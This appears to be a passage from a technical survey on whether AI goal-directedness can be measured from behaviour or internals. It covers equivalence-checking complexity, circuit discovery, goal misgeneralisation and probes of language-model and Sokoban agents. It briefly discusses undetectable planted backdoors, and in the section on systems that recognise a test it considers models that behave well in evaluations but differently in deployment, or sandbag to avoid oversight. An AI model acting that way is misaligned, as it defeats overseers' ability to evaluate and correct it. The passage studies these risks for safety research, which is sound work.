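Satisfiability belongs to *NP*, the class of problems in which a yes answer has a short proof that one can check quickly, in this case the solution itself. A fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved this. An input on which two networks disagree is a short proof that they differ, but there may be no short proof that two networks are equal. Checking that two ReLU networks are equal is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in *coNP*, the class of problems in which a *no* answer has a short proof.

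Wurm compares the numbers that networks output, but a deterministic policy depends only on which action gets the highest score. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that checking whether two ReLU networks always give the highest score to the same option is also coNP-complete. Allowing a margin of error doesn't help, because according to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), checking whether two networks' outputs always stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete as well. In the example with the formula, the largest difference between the two networks' outputs is either 0 or 1, so even a method that always estimated it with an error below ½ would solve satisfiability.

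When a system hides its goal until it receives a signal, it is even harder to determine whether some signal makes the network go right on *every* input that contains it. Wurm studies this as the problem of finding a *backdoor*, a trigger that someone has planted in a network. If the trigger consists of values from a finite list, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP and coNP. Unless these levels are the same, no method can find triggers with a reasonable number of calls to an equality checker.

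### What sampling can estimate

An *average* distance is much easier to estimate. Suppose one can draw states at random, with the probabilities that the distance uses as weights, and run both policies in each state. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, the share of sampled states in which the policies disagree is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples n satisfies

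n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,500 samples. The number doesn't depend on the size of the networks or on how many inputs are possible.

The visit-weighted distances can be estimated the same way. To draw a state with the discounted weights, one can run the system from its starting point and stop before each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a run lasts nine steps on average, so the runs take about 166,000 steps in total. The inequality also applies to the total variation distance, but not to the KL divergence, because the KL divergence has no upper limit.

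To estimate focus, one can reuse the same samples for every policy in the reference set. With a million reference policies, chosen before sampling, about 87,500 samples give 95% confidence that every estimated distance is within 0.01 of the true one. Running a million policies on that many states takes a lot of computation, but it is tractable. So Shimi's reply to Flint, that focus compares behaviour and not code, avoids the difficulty if the distance is an average and the reference set is finite.

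Sampling can't find rare exceptions, though. If a formula with 300 variables has a single solution, its network disagrees with "always go left" on one input in 2 × 10⁹⁰, and any realistic sample gives a distance of zero. Finding no disagreement in 18,500 samples shows, with 95% confidence, that the policies disagree on fewer than about one input in 6,000. A deceptive system could wait for a much rarer input. This bound also holds only for the distribution the samples came from, so it can't replace the worst case over environments that Collman proposed.

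### Networks with a memory

A *recurrent* network carries its internal state from one step to the next, so its actions can depend on the whole history. A simple example is a recurrent language model, a policy whose actions are the symbols it writes. It assigns a probability to every possible text.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) compares recurrent networks with finite machines, including probabilistic automata equivalent to the hidden Markov models Kiefer studied. If the network's numbers can have unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide in general whether the network and the machine give every text the same probability. The proof is another version of the halting argument. The network simulates a program and departs from a simple machine's probabilities only if that program halts. The simulation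 requires unlimited precision because a single unit stores a whole stack of symbols as the digits of one fraction. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that little else is necessary, since a network only four units wide can carry out any computation if applied repeatedly.

Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that no algorithm can compute any distance between such a network and a finite machine, which is true of exact distances. But they also show that an algorithm can decide whether any text's probability differs between the two models by more than a threshold c, provided each model's probabilities for all texts add up to 1. The algorithm lists texts until their total probability is at least 1 − c under each model. Any text not on the list then has a probability of at most c under both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

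For texts up to some length m, the problem is always decidable but can still be hard. Checking equality is EXP-hard, so some cases take exponential time. The proof uses texts that repeat a single letter, so there is only one text of each length, and the difficulty comes from the number of lengths. An m with 30 digits is short to write down but can allow nearly 10³⁰ lengths.

Deciding whether the largest difference in probability exceeds a threshold is NP-hard for texts of limited length, even when the network's numbers have only a few bits. This result gives little reason to worry about real networks, because the proof puts the logical formula into the automaton and uses a network with two units and no memory. The differences are also too small to matter for measuring goal-directedness. For a formula with 100 variables and the paper's suggested values, the largest difference is about 10⁻⁴⁰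 if the formula has a solution and slightly less if it doesn't.

A recurrent network with limited precision is a finite automaton, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that one can check whether two deterministic automata are equivalent in polynomial time. But the time is polynomial in the number of states, and a network with 256 units of 16 bits each has up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, or about 10¹²³³.

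### Reordered and redundant units

To compare the internals of two networks, one has to decide which unit in the first corresponds to which unit in the second. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't affect the output. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in 256! ways, or about 10⁵⁰⁷, all of which give the same policy. Subtracting one network's weights from the other's could therefore give a large distance between two copies of the same network whose units are in different orders.

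Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies a simple case in which one can solve this problem completely. The network has one hidden layer of h units and computes

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the signs of a unit's aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together leaves the network's output unchanged. With 256 units, this raises the number of equivalent networks to about 10⁵⁸⁴. As Flint warned, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to either behaviour or structure, since flipping one sign can change the function while flipping all three signs of the same unit does not.

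Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for almost all networks of this form, swaps and sign changes are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. The exceptions have redundant units. For example, 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(−2x − 1) uses two units to compute 4 tanh(2x + 1), which needs only one. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that removes all such redundancy in time proportional to h log h. After reducing both networks this way, one can give the remaining units standard signs, sort them, and check whether the networks match.

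This doesn't contradict the coNP-hardness result, which is about ReLU networks with more layers. The method also tests whether two networks output the same numbers, so two networks with the same deterministic policy can fail the test. For example, doubling all of a network's action scores changes the numbers but not which action has the highest score.

Approximate redundancy is much harder. Trained networks rarely have two units with exactly equal weights, but they may be close to a network that does. Farrugia-Roberts asks whether changing each weight by at most ε can produce a network that needs no more than r units, and proves that this problem is NP-complete. The difficulty is in choosing which units to merge. Suppose ε = 1 and three units have incoming weights of 5, 6 and 7, with equal biases. Moving all three weights to 6 lets us merge the units into one. A simple greedy method that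 starts with the first unit groups 5 with 6, finds that 7 is too far from 5, and ends up with two units. This method is fast, but it gives only an upper bound on the number of units needed.

The problem has the same form as focus, except that the reference set contains implementations (the networks that need at most r units) instead of policies. Needing at most r units is also a far simpler property than being mechanistically goal-directed in Mark Xu's sense.

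Deliberate concealment makes comparison even harder. Under certain assumptions, cryptographic obfuscation can rewrite two equivalent programs of the same size so that no efficient method can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Wurm describes a related result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient method can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

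### Finding the part responsible for a behaviour

Researchers who look inside networks usually look for a *circuit* rather than compare all the weights. A circuit is a small group of connected units that produces the behaviour of interest. If a robot's network contained one circuit that stored a goal and another that searched for ways to achieve it, the network would fit Xu's definition.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard it is to find circuits in feedforward networks. They call a circuit *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when one removes all the other units. A *local* circuit only has to do this on known inputs, while a *global* one has to do it on every possible input. Here are some of their results:

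| Task | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | in Σ₂ᴾ and NP-hard |
| Check that removing any few units from a given group changes nothing | coNP-complete | in Π₂ᴾ and coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit it can't do without | polynomial time | open |

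(Π₂ᴾ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᴾ for problems in which the no answers are the ones with proofs.)

The problem in the first row is hard even for a single known input because there are so many candidates. A network with 1,000 units has about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of 20 units. The global version is harder because each candidate also has to agree with the full network on every input, which is the equality problem again. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, and the standard kinds of approximation don't help either.

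The last row is easy because we can start with the whole network, which is sufficient, and remove units one at a time. If the output is different once all the units are gone, some removal must have been the first to change it. The units left just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the circuit needs the unit that was removed next. For 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests on a known input. The circuit may still contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful.

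Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. Such a method is good at finding circuits of the last kind, which can look like the smallest sufficient circuit without being close to it. They may also match the network on the test inputs but fail on others. Someone who found a "goal circuit" this way would know only that it reproduces the behaviour in the tests, and a structural definition of goal-directedness requires much more than that.

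### Several explanations for one network

Even with unlimited computing time, the search might not have a unique answer. A small example is a network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its hidden units and output are

- h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
- h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂, where anything above ½ means yes.

One explanation is that the network does arithmetic. It adds the inputs (h₁), computes the carry (h₂), and subtracts twice the carry from the sum to get the sum's last binary digit. Another explanation is that it does logic. The quantity h₁ − h₂ is 1 if at least one input is 1, h₂ is 1 if both are, and the network outputs 1 if the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0.

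A common way to test such explanations is to replace an internal quantity with the value it has on a different input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This kind of intervention is the basis of *causal abstraction*, in which an algorithm explains a network if we can map the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activity so that all these predictions hold. Both explanations pass every such test here. For instance, if we set "at least one" to false while leaving "both" true, the output becomes −1, which means no, as the logical explanation predicts.

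A single algorithm's variables may also fit several different parts of the network equally well. More generally, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to *any* algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. A distance between the algorithms that two networks implement would then be meaningless, because a network that looks up its moves could also count as one that searches for them.

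Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations, but both explanations in the example above use linear maps. Restricting the maps also relies on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a map may be, which is the same problem that contrived rewards raised for goals.

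One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict what the network does or help people control it. Both explanations of the small network would then be acceptable. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it weakens the structural view of goals. If "this network contains a goal" only means that we can predict the network well by describing it that way, the claim is close to Dennett's view of beliefs, except that the predictions cover internal activity as well as behaviour.

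### Comparing patterns of activity

In practice, researchers often compare networks without first identifying algorithms or matching individual units. They run both networks on the same inputs and measure how similar the patterns of activity are. A popular measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let X and Y be tables of the activations in one layer of each network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. The linear version of CKA is

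CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if inputs that look similar to one another in the first network's activity also do so in the second's.

CKA is quick to compute, works for layers of different sizes, and ignores the order of the units, so the 10⁵⁰⁷ orders are no longer a problem. But it is a poor measure of whether two networks work in the same way. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units whose activations are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.71.

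Deleting the second unit from the rescaled network gives a CKA of 0.99995 between the layers before and after the deletion, because the first unit has a hundred times the variance and dominates the result. Yet if the network's action depended only on the second unit, the deletion would completely change the policy. So CKA, whether high or low, doesn't show whether two policies are alike. Like a sampled behavioural distance, it also depends on the inputs chosen for the test.

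### Hard cases and typical ones

Complexity results are about the worst case. If a problem is coNP-complete, no method is fast on every pair of networks unless satisfiability can also be solved quickly in every case, but some methods may be fast on the pairs people care about. Programs can solve many large satisfiability problems that come up in practice, so Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into satisfiability.

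Teuber and colleagues show that exact comparison can work for networks with a common origin. Engineers often *prune* a network, removing weights to make it smaller, and want a proof that it still behaves like the original. Their tool, VeryDiff, passes a whole region of inputs through both networks together and bounds, layer by layer, how far apart their activations can be. For some networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose tool.

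VeryDiff is much better at showing that two networks' outputs are close than that their choices are the same. Tracking the differences between the networks did not help check whether both always rank the same option first, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limitation of the approach itself. A tiny change in the scores can reverse the order of two nearly equal options, and a large change can leave the order as it was. Teuber and colleagues had more success with a weaker condition that accounts for how confident a network is in its choice.

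For the related problem of proving that a network's output never exceeds a limit, the hard cases do not depend on perfectly arranged weights, which training might never produce. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) lets an adversary choose the network, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Even then, no method that is always correct can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or always leave at least a tenth of their clauses false, and this gap is too large for the noise to close. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, since the adversary's network still encodes a formula.

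Adolfi and colleagues are more pessimistic about circuits. They grant that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often give different answers from one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are some evidence against such a structure, but they could also mean that the methods are bad or that several circuits are equally good answers.

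Measuring goal-directedness would usually require comparing networks that are much less alike than a pruned network and its original. The reference policies used to compute focus may come from a different learning algorithm and from networks with a different number of units. VeryDiff relies on similarity between two networks' weights for its speed, and separately trained networks may not have similar weights, even if they behave almost identically.

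## Whether behaviour and internals come apart in trained systems

Two networks can act identically in every situation tested and then act differently in a new one. Experiments can show how easily this happens, and whether examining the networks' internals can help predict it.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained system remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully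 as before.

On the training levels, getting the coin and running to the right require the same actions, so the distance between the two policies is zero on any sample of those levels. This doesn't contradict Shimi's claim, which is about complete behaviour and so covers levels where the coin is somewhere else. Moving the coin is also a purely behavioural test.

The result is more of a problem for the definition of focus, because the agents that ran past the coin had trained on the coin's reward. They therefore belong to the reference set for the coin and have maximal focus on it. The definition could exclude them by requiring reference policies to train in the same environments where focus is measured. That would probably help, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it.

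Training doesn't always determine what the right goal is. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The training reward was equally consistent with both choices, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the trainers intended.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. One version of their definition involves predicting a system's actions from the policies that reinforcement learning would produce for each possible reward. This set of policies is very close to Shimi's reference set, and Langosco and colleagues call this version intractable. In a small grid world where they could calculate the comparison, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old location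 was an agent. The probability was only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. So a behavioural measure can distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, at least in a small environment.

Looking inside the CoinRun agents might have misled people about their goal. The agents had an *actor*, which chose the actions, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic, a natural place to look for the goal, gave its highest values to positions at the wall that ends each level, and the coin made no discernible difference to these values. But when the researchers let the character pass through that wall, it ran straight on in all 114 runs where it got that far. Anyone who took the critic's output as the agent's goal would have expected it to stop there. Shimi had warned against this kind of mistake.

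Collman proposed scoring a system in its worst environment, and a similar idea may help during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best possible in an environment. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is out of place in one level in 1,000. Running to the right then lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, which training might never correct, but the regret in the unusual levels can be 10. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average can lead to goal misgeneralisation, while minimising the worst expected regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

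### What one environment leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much one can infer from behaviour in a familiar environment. Their assumptions make this inference easier. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, which correctly predicts the effect of every decision in that environment. They also assume that the observer knows the utility function and has unlimited data about those effects.

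In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows that 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Treatment A succeeds for half of these patients and treatment B for all of them, while each treatment succeeds for a third of the other patients. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that produces this reading. The AI could have either of these models:

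| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit all the data, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to treatment once they take the drug. The observer can conclude only that treatment A will succeed for between 20% and 80% of patients. The lower bound counts the patients who naturally have the reading and do well, and the upper bound adds the unknown 60%. For treatment B, the range is 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

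If 90% of patients naturally had the reading, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 45% to 55% for A and 90% to 100% for B, so the observer could be sure the AI won't choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way. They also show that observing the system in several environments narrows the ranges.

However, if the system's information indicates that something about the blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the system may have learned a substitute for the intended utility and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. Anyone who had watched the CoinRun agents only on their training levels was in this position. If the observer knows that the substitute usually agrees with the intended utility, they can set some bounds again, though wider ones.

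So even for a perfectly rational system, a complete record of its behaviour in one environment doesn't fully determine its behaviour in others. This supports Shimi's view that predicting what a system will do requires looking inside it, but it doesn't show that current methods for doing so can supply the missing information.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It reasoned briefly and then chose one move. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side, with six wall densities ranging from completely open to a maze with no loops. Each combination of size and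 density had ten random grids, for a total of 300, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

The behavioural part of the study is close to what Shimi proposed. The researchers estimated the model's policy by counting its moves in each square and averaged that policy's Jensen–Shannon divergence from an optimal policy over the squares the model visited. The divergence grew as the grids got larger and denser. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

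These figures don't separate trying from ability. Everitt and colleagues attempted to do that by estimating what a model is capable of. The divergence also depends on how the researchers handled ties. When two moves are equally good, their optimal policy chooses each half the time. A model that always picks the same one gets a divergence of 0.22, about a third of the maximum, even though its choice is always optimal. If the reference set contained every optimal policy, the model's distance from it would be zero. Measuring the share of moves that are optimal also avoids this problem.

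A better test of the goal is whether the model performs equally well after changes that shouldn't matter. Arghal and colleagues reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any of their measures. This is impressive for a language model, since rotating a grid completely rearranges the text that describes it.

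The researchers then added keys. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The second figure is less striking than it looks. About 97% of the moves in these runs were optimal, so moves towards the key were only about 2% of the total. Some mistakes would also have been towards the key by chance, perhaps around half in an open area, where nearly every move is either towards the key or away from it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, for example from texts about games. The prompt might also have contributed, since it described how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door.

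In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of its runs. A measure of distance from optimal behaviour can't detect this preference, because both paths are optimal. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0%) than without it (74.3%). To find the preference, someone had to suspect that keys mattered and design a grid to test that.

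### What the model's activations revealed

Arghal and colleagues then used *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. One probe took the activations just before the model began reasoning, together with the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids, so either the information was not stored in a simple form, or the more powerful probe was working out part of the answer itself.

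The probe found 83–99% of the goals and 72–100% of the model's positions, but it also gave the same labels to neighbouring squares, so the decoded maps were blurry. Its best guess at either location was still less than two squares away on average, even on the largest grids. The probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

These decoded maps may help distinguish failures caused by an inaccurate map from failures caused by a lack of goal-directedness. If the model's map puts the goal in the wrong place, a bad move on the real grid may be a good one on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures came from inaccurate maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

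This conclusion needs a stronger comparison. Even a map with the goal in a random place would make some bad moves look good, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded maps did (about 87% against 82.5% on average). Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the 82.5% figure, but adding positions makes more moves count as optimal, much as adding policies to a reference set can only reduce a distance.

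Another probe was used to decode the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Its advantage over a better baseline is probably smaller, because routes often continue in the same direction and guesses that took this into account would be right more than 0.1% of the time.

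These results don't show that the model uses the information the probes found. To test that, the researchers replaced some activations with activations from a grid where the model's position or the goal was different. Doing this in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Doing it in all layers at once could change the move, but this replaces too much of the computation to identify a part that stores the goal.

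Unlike a count of optimal moves, the probes offered a possible reason for each mistake. But behavioural tests could investigate the same reasons, for example by asking the model where the goal is before it moves. So far the internal evidence mostly suggests hypotheses about this model's behaviour, and the researchers learned most about its goals from a behavioural test, the one with the useless key.

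### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have had more success with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. The character can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. They solved more puzzles when they had extra time to process the board, which suggested that they planned ahead. But a complicated set of heuristics might also have improved with extra time.

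Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in one network's activations. For each square, they used a linear probe to predict whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes had 160 parameters and did far better than probes trained on the board. The decoded pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew from both ends and changed when a route was blocked. When the researchers made the character stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

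Bush and colleagues also tried to change the network's plans, using the patterns their probes had learned. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and added these patterns to the network's activations to make it take the long route. When they redirected the character's own path, this worked in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, while random patterns of similar size worked in 28–34%. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random patterns.

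*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. Of the network's 96 channels (grids of numbers that correspond to the board), 59 stored planned paths. For example, high activity at one place in a "right" channel meant that a box there would later move right. Erasing the memory in these channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Particular sets of weights extended paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At obstacles, negative activity spread back along a path and removed its last few steps, leaving room for another route.

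Taufeeque and colleagues could then predict how to change the network's abilities. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards, but when they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board. This is only one puzzle, but it is good evidence that they understood how the planning works. They couldn't have worked out which weights to change from records of the network's moves on small boards.

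The network clearly contains something like the optimisation process in Mark Xu's definition of mechanistic goal-directedness. A separate goal is harder to find. Some channels mark the targets, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be spread through the weights that start and extend the paths. Both teams changed only the network's plan, so neither tested for a separate goal of the kind Xu describes.

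### Systems that recognise a test

Internal evidence would be most valuable if a system could tell when someone was testing it. Such a system could pursue the intended goal in tests and another goal in real use, so its behaviour in tests would not reveal the other goal.

Suppose a system recognises 99% of tests and acts on a different goal whenever it thinks it is in real use. If each test involves one decision, its measured distance from the intended policy is at most 0.01, while its distance in real use could be close to 1. A set of 300 tests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that the system didn't recognise, but its behaviour on that test would probably look like a rare mistake. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of the distance under test conditions, but not of the distance in real use.

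Arghal and colleagues cite research in which language models behaved deceptively or deliberately did badly during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. They consider the evidence that models scheme on purpose limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret. But the calculation doesn't depend on deliberate deception. A system could learn to respond differently to the typical wording of a test without planning to mislead the tester, much as the CoinRun agents learned to rely on where the coin usually was.

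If researchers could read a language model's plans as well as they can read a Sokoban network's, they might notice a different goal before the model acted on it. The probes used on GPT-OSS-20B do not let them read its plans nearly that well.

### Whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like structure

The Sokoban networks developed a planning mechanism because it helped them solve puzzles. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture more generally. One possible meaning of "agent-like architecture" is a system that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. *Agent structure problem* describes the idea as a conjecture that still lacks a formal statement, and says it became better known when John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress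 on it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that bears on one part of this question. They consider a system that accepts many different goals, including long sequences of subgoals, and whose chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the system's policy alone, their algorithm can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If the true probability is P and the system can handle goals with n steps, the error is at most

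√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A version of the recycling robot could follow such instructions. When its battery is high, a search leaves the battery low half the time, so P = 0.5. If the robot does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 51 steps, the estimate is within about 0.11 of P. If it does so on goals with up to 5,001 steps, the estimate is within about 0.011.

The algorithm gives the system a choice between two goals and records which one it pursues. In a simplified version, the robot must commit in advance to one of two outcomes, either that at most k of its next n searches will drain the battery, or that more than k will. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. Without looking at any code, an observer can vary k to find where the robot's choice changes, which will be near half of n, and so estimate the probability that a search drains the battery.

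Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for it, but the estimates were still accurate when its average performance was good. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to systems that only pursue immediate outcomes, since even a perfect one may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

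The proof assumes that the system sees the full state of its environment and acts deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result under weaker assumptions.

*General agents contain world models* proves a theorem about policies, though its title suggests one about internal structure. The theorem applies to every implementation of a sufficiently competent policy, including an enormous lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history. An observer could recover the same world model from the table as from a program that plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that a system uses the model for planning. The theorem does rule out a small table like the robot's, because two entries can't hold enough information to respond well to so many goals.

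Garrabrant didn't regard a giant lookup table as an immediate counterexample to his conjecture, because the only way to create such a table may be to search for it with an agent-like system. He therefore considered a broader claim, in which the agent-like architecture may be in the program, the history that produced it, or the process that brought it to someone's attention. He mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to the original question.

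Including a program's history makes the conjecture easier to defend but less useful for prediction. The training process that produced the CoinRun agents searched for policies that would collect the coin. This satisfies the broader conjecture, but the agents ran past the coin when it was moved.
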